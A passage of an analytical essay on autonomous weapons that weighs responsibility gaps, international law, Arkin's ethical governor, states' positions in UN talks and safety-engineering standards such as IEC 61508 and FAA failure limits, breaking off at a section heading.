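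Another reply also targets premise 4 but keeps the link between responsibility and control. It distinguishes controlling a particular result from controlling a risk. Someone who drops a brick from a bridge onto a busy road does not control which car it hits, or whether it hits one. But he created the danger by dropping it, and nobody would accept his lack of control over its path as an excuse. Similarly, the commander in case A does not control which vehicle the munition attacks, but does control whether it is in the air. On this view, the commander is responsible for exposing everyone in those four square kilometres to the risk.

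The commander may have had much better reasons than the man with the brick, so being responsible for the risk need not mean being guilty. The coxswain of a lifeboat who puts to sea in a storm and loses a crew member has to explain the decision to the family, even if it was the right one. The reply is partly convincing, but it makes the commander answerable for the launch and not for the choice of victim. It also assumes that the commander had a fair idea of the risk. If the army's tests were badly wrong, the commander accepted a different risk from the real one, and anyone looking for someone to blame has to turn to the testers.

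These replies show that "responsible" is ambiguous. If it means "to blame for this death", the commander may well not be responsible, but then premise 1 is too demanding, because many deaths in ordinary wars are nobody's fault. If it means "obliged to explain the death and make amends", premise 1 is reasonable, but the commander is responsible and premise 4 is false. A commander who uses a weapon with no idea how often it goes wrong is to blame for using it. The argument therefore gives armies a strong reason not to use a weapon whose behaviour nobody can estimate, but it does not show that all highly autonomous weapons are impermissible.

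Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, also rejects premise 1, but more directly, arguing that responsibility gaps need not be a problem even if they exist. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a gap in responsibility already implies that something is missing. This objection is mostly about wording, and Königs could use a more neutral term.

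Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer better grounds for concern. If people know that they will always have an excuse, they have less reason to take care. Victims may find it harder to get compensation, and an angry public may look for a scapegoat. Königs is right that an isolated blameless death does not have these effects, but a weapon that routinely caused such deaths could have all of them. Governments could limit the harm by paying families promptly and by disciplining careless staff whether or not anyone had died.

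### What a court would have to prove

To illustrate the legal position, suppose the munition in case A carries the profile for armoured vehicles. At minute 22, it mistakes a tractor and trailer for one and kills the farmer driving. The commander had chosen the area and the half-hour limit, and an operator was watching.

A lawyer might start with the planning. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds most states but not the United States, places the duties of precaution and proportionality on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". To establish a breach, the lawyer would have to find something feasible that the commander failed to do. Perhaps the commander could have checked a photograph taken that morning, which showed tractors at work, or read test reports showing that the software confused farm machinery with armour. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*,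 argues that the article's general duty to take constant care of civilians implies that soldiers must understand how their weapons work, in which case not having read the test reports would not excuse the commander.

Autonomy makes a breach harder to prove because the commander assessed a profile, an area and a period of time, relying on other people's tests, and never assessed the tractor itself. If the testers never tried the software on a tractor pulling that kind of trailer, nobody at headquarters could have known about the problem. Spadaro notes that a failure to take precautions is also not in itself an international crime, although the state may have to answer for it.

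A criminal conviction requires much more. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try people for intentionally directing attacks against civilians. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, its founding treaty, prosecutors must normally prove "intent and knowledge". The court's appeals judges have interpreted this as requiring that the accused was virtually certain of what would happen. The commander wanted to destroy armoured vehicles and thought a mistake unlikely, which falls far short of virtual certainty.

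Large numbers complicate this. Suppose tests put the chance of a wrongful strike at 1 in 200 flights. A commander who launches one munition can honestly expect it to hit no civilians, but one who launches 1,000 should expect about five wrongful strikes, with a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one. The second commander is virtually certain that some civilian will die, but not that any given flight will kill one. It would be hard to call this intentionally attacking civilians, because by the same reasoning most generals who fight a long war with artillery would be criminals.

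Some rules set a lower standard. Additional Protocol I treats certain attacks on civilians as grave breaches if they are committed "wilfully", which includes recklessness according to the ICRC's commentary. The legal scholar Marta Bo has examined whether a similar standard, which requires only that a person foresee a risk and accept it, could fill the gap at the ICC. She found that it would work only in specific circumstances, according to the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC statute*. Relying on an autonomous system changes what the people around it can know, so in most cases they would not have foreseen the particular danger clearly enough.

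Prosecuting the operator may also be difficult, even though the operator watched the munition and had a button to stop it. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) gives an example close to case A, in which a weapon programmed to attack tanks goes for a bus full of civilians and its operator does not intervene. It identifies the criminalisation of such failures to act as one of the weak points in the law. It may matter a great deal whether the operator failed to notice the risk or saw it and let the attack go ahead. In case A, to hold the operator responsible for the killing, prosecutors would have to show that the operator recognised the tractor, had a working radio link and still had time to press the button.

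A prosecutor who turned to the programmers would face other obstacles. Spadaro points out that a war crime requires a connection to an armed conflict and a causal link between the accused's conduct and the harm. The software that could not recognize a tractor may have been written in peacetime, years earlier and for a different customer.

Command responsibility might avoid these problems. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than virtual certainty. Some lawyers have therefore proposed treating the munition as a subordinate, arguing that a commander can deploy, restrict and withdraw it much as he can a soldier.

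Spadaro rejects this for three reasons. First, the doctrine concerns control over people, and deciding where and when to use a weapon does not make the weapon a subordinate. Second, a commander must be able to punish offenders or hand them over for trial, which is impossible with a machine. Third, the doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, including its mental element, and a munition cannot intend anything in the legal sense. If the operator did not intend to kill a civilian either, there is no crime for which the commander can share responsibility.

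A defender of the proposal can reply that commanders sometimes answer for killings by soldiers who have an excuse, such as insanity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional among soldiers but would apply every time a machine killed. She also warns that stretching the doctrine would make commanders criminally liable for mere negligence. Her reading of current law seems right, although a legislature could decide to hold people who deploy such weapons to a stricter standard.

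Once a first mistake has shown the army that the munition attacks tractors, everyone involved is on notice. Spadaro thinks the commander might then have to ground the weapon until it is fixed. An operator who launched it over farmland again, knowing what it would probably do, could meet at least the lower standards of guilt, and a commander who allowed this could be guilty too. The criminal law may therefore do little for the first farmer killed, but it could protect others if the army investigates that death and tells its units what it found.

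Human crews benefit from the same rules. In October 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people in an attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none of them, on the ground that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who favours autonomous weapons, argued in 2023 that critics overstate the accountability problem. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that mistakes in war, whether or not AI caused them, will always leave accountability gaps. If she is right, Kunduz is a reason to improve the law for human crews and does not justify tolerating the same result from machines.

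State responsibility does not require proof of anyone's state of mind. The farmer's government would have to show that the strike was an act of the attacking state and that it broke an international obligation. Autonomy hardly affects the first requirement, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and could not excuse the munition's strike as private conduct. The second is harder to meet, because a mistaken strike may not have broken any rule if the army took every feasible precaution. The attacking state would also hold the evidence. The farmer's family usually cannot bring the case itself, so it depends on its own government to make the claim and on there being a court with jurisdiction over both states.

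States sometimes pay compensation for deaths their forces cause. In July 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice in 1996, paying $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Sparrow's list of candidates omits the state. Adding the state weakens premise 6, at least if what matters is that someone explains the death and compensates the family, but it does not satisfy people who want to see a guilty person punished.

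The family could also sue the manufacturer, but would normally have to prove that the munition was defective and that the defect caused the death. A weapon that kills one civilian is not necessarily defective, especially if its maker told the army how often it would go wrong, and the software that might show whether it was defective is likely to be secret. In the United States, the case would probably end before the family could try to prove a defect, because military contractors can claim an immunity that makers of automated cars do not have. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued both the government and companies that had worked on the ship's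 Aegis air-defence system, and a federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concluded from obstacles like these that commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers would all probably escape liability, and it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its account of the obstacles is largely sound, but several of them have little to do with autonomy. A family whose relative dies in a strike by a piloted drone faces the same immunities and secrecy, and a ban would not remove them. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would have to compensate victims without proof that any individual was guilty. That would do more for the farmer's family than a prosecution that is likely to fail.

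### Answering for a death and being able to prevent it

A state could formally close the gap by making one general legally answerable for every strike by an autonomous weapon, but that would not have prevented the farmer's death. If the general could not have known about the tractor or stopped the munition, punishing him would be the injustice Sparrow warned about. Employers sometimes do something similar when they blame a supervisor for an accident the supervisor could not have prevented.

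A person can also have the power to prevent a death without having to answer for it. An operator might have a clear picture and a reliable abort button, while nobody records the operator's name or reviews their decisions. That operator could save the farmer but would face no consequences for doing nothing. The proposed rule requires both the power to intervene and accountability, because it is fair to demand an explanation from people who could have acted, and they are more likely to act if they expect to have to give one.

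*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter published by a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, describes how AI could weaken the expectation that someone must answer for each death. Confidence scores and approval procedures can distance leaders from the killing until it feels "technically authorized rather than personally owned". The chapter proposes reasserting human commanders' responsibility rather than banning military AI. That may make commanders more careful about what they launch, but it gives them no new way to stop a munition already in the air.

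The demand that someone answer for each death does not, by itself, require that the operator be able to stop each strike. If the commander in case A had read the test results, checked the fields that morning, kept the flight short and recorded all of this, the commander could give the farmer's family an honest account of the decision even if the radio had failed at minute 10. People who want the operator to be able to stop each strike therefore need a further argument, such as that this would save lives or that the victim is owed a human decision. The commander would still have trouble explaining why the munition selected the tractor, because its sensors and software were destroyed in the explosion. A full explanation would require the munition to transmit what it detected before it hit, which it cannot do if the enemy is jamming its radio.

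## The view that results and existing law are enough

The farmer in case A would probably care more about how likely he is to be killed than about who answers for his death. Some roboticists, military officers and governments judge autonomous weapons the same way. They see no need for a further rule about who or what makes the final decision if a weapon wrongly kills fewer people than the alternatives do and its users obey IHL.

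### Soldiers as the standard of comparison

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for this view in a 2009 book, which he summarised in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expects robots eventually to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and he thinks soldiers set a low standard. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on American troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked non-combatants or damaged Iraqi property. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops who were angry, or who had lost a member of their team, behaved worse.

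As Heyns acknowledged, a robot would not act out of panic or revenge, and it has no life to protect. A commander can therefore have it hold its fire until the target is confirmed, even if the delay gets it destroyed. Arkin adds that robots could combine information from many sensors faster than people can, and could report crimes by the soldiers around them. They might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. His example is the Vincennes, whose crew shot down the Iranian airliner because they believed a fighter was diving at them, although the ship's own system showed the aircraft climbing.

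The most convincing of these advantages is that a robot can be sacrificed, but this does not require autonomy. Someone operating a robot by remote control is not in danger either, and can also wait before firing. Arkin thinks distance creates a different problem, because people who kill from far away can avoid thinking of their victims as human. His survey evidence covers attitudes and mistreatment, not how often troops killed civilians, so it provides no human death rate to compare with a robot's.

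### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech designed an "ethical governor" to make a robot obey the law, naming it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. A human must first authorise the robot to use lethal force and accept responsibility for it. The governor then checks each proposed attack in four steps:

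1. The sensors assign the target to a category, such as combatant, with a measure of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold set for the mission, the robot holds its fire and may move to get a better look.
2. The governor goes through a list of prohibitions, which programmers have written as logical statements. One forbids attacking a target close to a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly troops to take the person prisoner.
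3. The governor checks the mission's orders. Unless at least one of them positively requires the attack, the robot does not fire.
4. The software compares weapons and firing positions, looking for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to its surroundings. If the harm would still be too great for the target's military value, it tries a less powerful weapon. When it runs out of weapons, it gives up the attack.

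In one of Arkin's test cases, a drone finds an enemy convoy in an area where it is permitted to attack. A hospital is to the west of the convoy, a block of flats to the north and a taxi to the south. The governor must find a way to attack that sufficiently spares all three, or hold fire.

These checks depend on accurate information. If the software classifies the farmer's tractor as an armoured vehicle with 99 per cent confidence, the tractor will pass the first step and may pass the rest. Arkin assumed that accurate recognition would come, but in 2010 he listed it among the "daunting problems" that remained. The fourth step also needs numbers for military value and civilian harm, although lawyers have no agreed scale for comparing the two. And the governor restrains a robot only as long as its owners want it to. Changing the stored laws of war requires two people's permission, but an army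 that wanted to break the law could have two of its own members approve the change.

The governor never got beyond a prototype that ran in simulation. When the science writer Paul Hyman asked Arkin whether the Pentagon meant to use it, he replied that researchers hand in a project and get "little or no feedback". Arkin has since worked with the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin on a related idea, which is to test a weapon before battle instead of restraining it with software during battle. The money came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV, which seeks ways to measure how well autonomous weapons follow ethical norms. The programme develops benchmarks, not weapons or the software for them, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner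 and colleagues, describes running a weapon through many simulated variants of a mission and scoring it. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers that it does better.

Arkin is more cautious than some of the people who cite him. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he wrote that robots could outperform soldiers in obeying the law, "but not soon and not easily". He meant narrow tasks in wars between states, with robots working alongside soldiers, and he supported Heyns's call for a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He opposed an immediate ban because nobody had yet researched whether robots would protect civilians better. If they would, he thought there might even be a moral duty to use them. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch,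 which wanted the ban, had itself called for the use of precision-guided munitions in cities.

### The American list of humanitarian benefits

Arkin was writing mostly about future robots. The US government based its case on equipment that armies already had or were developing. In the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE, it listed five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians. Most of its examples would be legal under the proposed rule:

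| Benefit | Examples in the working paper | Would the proposed rule restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that disarm themselves | Mines that self-destruct; anti-aircraft shells that destroy themselves before they fall to the ground | No, this only prevents harm |
| Better knowledge of where civilians are | AI that searches hours of drone video | No, a person still decides whether to attack |
| Better predictions of damage | Software that estimates civilian harm in minutes, not hours or days | No, for the same reason |
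| More accurate strikes | Laser-guided bombs; submunitions that find armoured vehicles | Only if the weapon selects the target |
| Less need to fire in self-defence | Robots that scout for ambushes; microphones that locate a gunman in under a second; guns that shoot down rockets | No, unless the guns are likely to hit someone |

The paper's most striking example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam. American aircraft attacked it for seven years, with hundreds of sorties and bombs, before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Greater accuracy meant fewer bombs, which is safer for people living nearby. But because airmen chose the bridge and aimed the laser at it, the example shows the value of accurate guidance and has no bearing on whether a weapon should select its own targets.

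The closest match to case A is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases submunitions with sensors for finding tanks and other armoured vehicles. The older alternative scattered explosives over the whole area, so the newer weapon may well be safer for a farmer there. The American case needs this kind of comparison, but the paper gives no figures for either weapon's civilian victims. Its argument is stronger against a badly drafted ban, which might discourage armies from fitting self-destruct mechanisms, than against the proposed rule.

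The United States (2019) continued to make this case, adding that the technology could help armies investigate possible violations and track unexploded munitions. Its *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) proposed that the GGE begin by cataloguing examples of the same five benefits.

### The legal case against new rules

The legal argument is that a special rule for autonomous weapons would do nothing useful, because IHL already applies to every weapon. If an autonomous weapon cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians where its users want to send it, IHL already forbids using it there. If it can, and its users also meet their other duties, a special rule would only forbid attacks that are otherwise lawful.

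The United States accepts the need for some human involvement but objects to a fixed standard of control. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), it said that the key issue was ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes how, in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". On this view, the right amount of human involvement depends on the system and the setting. A gun that defends a base against drones may need less than a loitering munition over a city. The delegation also regularly argues, on grounds of military advantage rather than civilian protection, that a fixed standard would handicap armies whose enemies ignored it.

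A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the six months to September 2026. The United States preferred something like guidelines to a treaty, and Russia, India and Türkiye supported it, according to Le Poidevin (2026) in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Opponents of a binding agreement are a minority. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts only about a dozen, as Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, but they include several of the states most able to build autonomous weapons.

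The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records Russia's position at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia's delegate said that international humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. He called human control an important means of ensuring compliance, but said that states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves. That leaves other states little basis to object that Russia's control is too weak. Russia could describe the choice of where to send a V2U drone as control, even if nobody approves or supervises its attacks.

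On 4 September, shortly before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record how Türkiye understood the text, according to another United Nations transcript. The delegate said that references to control and human judgement created no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Where the text said that states "must" do something, it referred only to each state's existing obligations. Türkiye also did not want the work to become a step towards a binding treaty.

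Türkiye's statement shows a problem with the claim that existing law is enough, because states are not all bound by the same law. Russia has joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the most detailed rules on precautions, but Türkiye and the United States have not. Customary law binds all three, but Türkiye declined to accept that the rules in the GGE's text were settled customary law. The United States itself told the September meeting that experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. A law can be adequate even if its application is disputed, but the dispute makes it harder to show that a weapon's users have complied with it.

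Some lawful attacks might also be worth forbidding because compliance with the rule would be easier to check. Speed limits similarly apply to skilled drivers who could safely go faster, because the police cannot assess every driver's skill. Other states cannot easily examine a munition's software or what its commander knew, but they could more easily check whether the weapon has a working abort link. Whether this justifies the proposed rule depends on how much protection the forbidden attacks would have offered.

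### The argument from lives saved

Supporters of autonomous weapons think they could offer a great deal. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay from 2023, warns that most proposed restrictions are well intentioned but likely to put "additional lives at risk". The moral argument behind such warnings runs as follows:

1. In some kinds of attack, an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill fewer people than the soldiers or weapons an army would otherwise use.
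2. Requiring that a person be able to stop each strike would keep the army from using that weapon, at least where its radio link might fail.
3. The army would then carry out the same attacks by the more harmful means.
4. So the requirement would cost innocent lives.
5. It is wrong to impose a requirement that costs innocent lives unless it achieves something important enough to justify them.

A person who can only stop strikes cannot cause a wrongful one, so any harm from a human veto is indirect. If the operator in case A sees the tractor and aborts, the farmer lives. If the operator mistakes a tank for a tractor and aborts, no civilian dies at that moment, but the tank may later shell a village. Harm could also follow if jamming leads the army to give up the munition and fire artillery across the fields instead. An army could combine Arkin's governor with a human veto, so that a strike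 went ahead only if both allowed it. This should reduce wrongful strikes but would also let more legitimate targets escape.

The argument is strongest when the alternative really is artillery. If the munition would hit the farmer 1 time in 200 and a barrage would kill him 1 time in 20, a law requiring the barrage would be hard to justify to him. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that advises the US military, similarly recommended that the CCW talks focus on preventing unintended attacks by whatever means, rather than on procedures such as human control.

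### Measuring wrongful deaths and predicting them elsewhere

Comparing machines with soldiers requires knowing how often each kills the wrong people, and estimates for human forces can differ widely. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported on nearly 150 sites of air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five of the American-led coalition's strikes there had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. If a machine killed civilians in one strike out of 50, its record would be worse than the human crews' by the coalition's figures but ten times better by the journalists'.

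Testing a machine is easier, because testers know what they have put in front of it, but it still takes a lot of work. To be 95 per cent confident that a munition attacks the wrong target fewer than four times in 1,000, they would need about 750 realistic trials without a mistake. They would also have to decide which mistakes count. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure, and the same criticism applies to anyone who promises that the weapons will be more reliable than people. Measurement is still possible, but armies would have to investigate deaths much more thoroughly than the coalition did.

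A good test result is also of little use if the battlefield differs from the test range. The United States exported the CBU-105 on the basis that no more than 1 per cent of its submunitions would fail to explode. After a Saudi-led coalition used it in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch found so many duds that it doubted the figure. Recognition errors can be worse, because every copy of a program makes the same ones, while soldiers in an unfamiliar place do not all make the same mistake at once. If 1,000 munitions all mistake tractors for targets, they may perform well in winter and then start killing farmers at harvest time.

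Armies could limit the weapons to conditions like those of the tests, which would suit the narrow tasks Arkin had in mind. That does not justify using them wherever a commander thinks they will work. Armies can test how well a given program works in a new setting before they send it there.

### Whether easier killing means more killing

A machine that makes fewer mistakes per attack may still cause more deaths by making attacks easier. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 10 people in every 1,000 attacks, and a machine wrongly kills four. Over 1,000 attacks, the machine saves six lives. But if armies respond by making 2,500 attacks, the machine wrongly kills 10 people, as many as the soldiers did in 1,000. If they make more than 2,500, more innocent people die than before.

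Arkin's own evidence gives some reason to worry about this. He cites the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall, who reported that only 15 per cent of the American infantrymen he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy in a given engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Later historians have doubted Marshall's figures. But if many soldiers really are reluctant to fire, replacing them with machines would remove a restraint on every kind of killing. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may also go to war more readily, an objection that Arkin lists and says he has answered elsewhere.

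Bell (2025), in a paper for the US Army War College, looks for precedents in unrestricted submarine warfare, landmines and "signature" drone strikes, in which American crews attacked people whose behaviour fitted a pattern without knowing who they were. The drone strikes are the most relevant because armed drones were accurate by the standards of earlier bombing, but also made it practical to attack for years in parts of Pakistan where the United States was unlikely to send troops. In Gaza, the Israeli program Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in the first phase of the war that began in 2023, according to the Lieber Institute. Analysts working by hand probably would not have produced such a long list so quickly.

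These cases do not prove that easier attacks lead to more wrongful deaths overall. Nobody knows how many strikes there would have been without the drones, and a Pakistani ground offensive might have killed more civilians than the drones did. More attacks could also shorten a war, but that too is an empirical question, and comparing mistakes per attack cannot answer it. A government that relies on the argument from lives saved has to estimate total deaths, including those in attacks it would not otherwise have made.

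No experiment could show that saving lives outweighs everything else the rule might protect, so better test results would not change the mind of someone like Asaro. People who judge weapons by their results, by contrast, are committed to accepting restrictions if the results are bad. Arkin accepts this commitment. He wrote in 2013 that he was not averse to an outright ban, and he supported holding the weapons back until they met the standard. Neither the United States nor Russia has offered to hold them back until then.

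## The view from safety engineering

Civilian regulators routinely keep a dangerous machine out of service until its maker has shown that it will seldom hurt anyone. Neither government has offered to do the same. Like Arkin, the engineers who design such machines judge automation by the accidents it causes and prevents. They give control to the machine or to a person, whichever is safer. They are stricter than Arkin in that they set a maximum failure rate before anyone may use the machine.

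### Hazards, failure rates and shutdown

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps the rate of dangerous failures of a control system below a set limit. Its main standard, IEC 61508, dates from 1998, and the railway, chemical and nuclear industries have standards based on it. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, why engineers wanted a standard. Before the 1980s, the systems that shut down a dangerous plant used simple electrical relays, which engineers understood well. When computers arrived, many engineers doubted they were fit for the job, because a software fault can stay hidden for a long time until an unusual condition triggers it. The standard set out what a manufacturer has to do to justify using computers in these systems.

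Safety engineering starts with a hazard analysis. People who design, run and maintain the machine work out what could go wrong, how often it might happen and how bad the result would be. A washing machine's door, for example, might open while the drum is turning, which could cause anything from a wet floor to crushed fingers. If that risk is higher than the company or the regulator will accept, the designers add a safety function, such as a lock that holds the door shut until the drum stops.

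The designers then give the safety function one of four integrity levels, which set how reliable it must be. If the function has to act less than once a year, the standard limits how often it may fail when needed. If it acts more often or continuously, the standard limits its dangerous failures per hour.

| Integrity level | Failures when needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures (frequent or continuous functions) |
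|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 hours to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million hours to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million hours to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million hours to 1 in 1 billion |

IEC (2022), an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard, gives an example. If a machine would kill someone about once in 10 years without a safety function, a level 1 function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years. The insulin pump in case B works continuously, so the hourly limits apply to it. It gives 12 doses an hour, and one dose in a billion kills, so a pump causes a death about once in 83 million hours, which is near the top of level 3.

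A low failure rate is little help if the designers specified the wrong behaviour. The IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, which found that 44 per cent were caused mainly by faulty specifications. The munition in case A might correctly recognise a tank and destroy it while the crew are climbing out with their hands raised. Every component would have worked, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote a specification that ignored surrender.

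The standard also separates the system that runs a machine from the system that makes it safe. In a chemical plant, the control system keeps the pressure where the operators want it. If the pressure rises too far, a separate safety system opens a relief valve, whatever the control system is doing. Designers cannot avoid the need for a safety system by promising a near-perfect control system. They may not claim that the control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours unless they have built it to the standard's rules.

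Arkin's ethical governor would not count as an independent safeguard, because it relies on the weapon's own sensors and recognition software. An operator watching through a separate camera would be more independent. Shutdown also requires a safe state, in which the machine can do no harm. A factory press can stop, and a munition can dive into an empty field, but an airliner cannot safely shut down in flight.

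Finally, someone must have overall responsibility for the safety functions for as long as the machine is in use, which can be 30 years. According to Lundteigen, this includes training staff, recording failures and recalculating the failure rate from experience. If a function proves less reliable than required, the owner has to test it more often or replace parts. The responsible engineer answers for the failure rate and may have had no chance to prevent any particular accident, so this is not the kind of responsibility Sparrow was looking for.

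According to Lundteigen, the current edition of the standard, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. An AI system's training data specifies its behaviour only implicitly, and nobody can review a trained network line by line as they would ordinary code. For now, a civilian manufacturer could not certify a safety function that relied on the kind of neural network a munition might use to tell tanks from tractors. BSI, the British standards body, describes a draft of the next edition that would allow some AI software, with extra requirements for one class of it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the final version in early 2027.

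### The limit for aircraft

Aviation has the best-known limit. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, grades failures by their consequences. A catastrophic failure, which would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. For a hazardous failure, which might kill or seriously injure a small number of people other than the crew, the limit is one in 10 million per flight hour. A single failure must also never cause a catastrophe.

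According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted all of an aircraft's systems together to cause fewer than one accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures could cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each failure a limit of one in a billion hours.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing. Engineers instead use backup parts and calculate how often all of them would fail together. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is wrong if one cause, such as a mistake in shared software, can disable both parts. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for common causes, and treats the numbers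 as only part of the evidence. Backing up target-recognition software with a second copy of itself would achieve little, because both copies would contain the same mistakes.

Suppose again that the munition in case A kills someone wrongly once in 200 flights. At half an hour per flight, that is one wrongful death per 100 flight hours, or 100,000 times the limit for a hazardous failure in an airliner. An army could fairly reply that artillery would fail the same test. Even so, a weapon could kill wrongly much less often than soldiers do and still fall far short of aviation safety standards.

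### When the pilot or driver cannot act

Some automatic systems exist because people cannot always react. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose track of where the ground is. Three-quarters of deaths in the F-16 occur when a working aircraft flies into the ground, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Since 2014, the Air Force has fitted many F-16s with software that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the software rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

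Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents on its page *Auto GCAS*. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee it saved after he passed out in the air. If the system had needed his approval, he would have died. Its designers still limited what it can do. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, and Defence Blog reports that a conscious pilot can override it.

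Automatic emergency braking does a similar job in cars. Sensors detect an obstacle, and the car brakes if the driver does not. According to Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, it prevents about half of rear-end crashes. The proposed rule would not restrict either system, because pulling up or braking is unlikely to kill anyone.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automatic function itself was the danger. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which lowered the aircraft's nose if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times, and each time MCAS lowered it again. He then handed over to the first officer, who could not keep the nose up, and the aircraft dived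 into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines crew. They followed the advice Boeing had issued after the first crash and cut power to the motor MCAS was using. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel that did the same job. They switched the motor back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and all 157 people on board died.

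Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and correct it within seconds, so it rated such an activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. That rating made it easier to justify using a single sensor. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a redesign the fleet could suffer about 15 similar crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 reacted correctly.

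Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited it so that pilots can always overpower it. Congress passed a law in 2020 in response to the crashes. In its guidance, the FAA now asks manufacturers to document how quickly they expect pilots to respond to failures. It also tells them to consider the mistakes crews can reasonably be expected to make.

The pilots already had the authority to overrule the machine, and a supporter of the proposed rule could point out that they were right to resist it. But the Lion Air crew did not know what they were fighting, and the Ethiopian crew had no control that worked at that speed. A right to override does little without the information, time and means to use it, which the rule also requires.

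### When an override makes people safer

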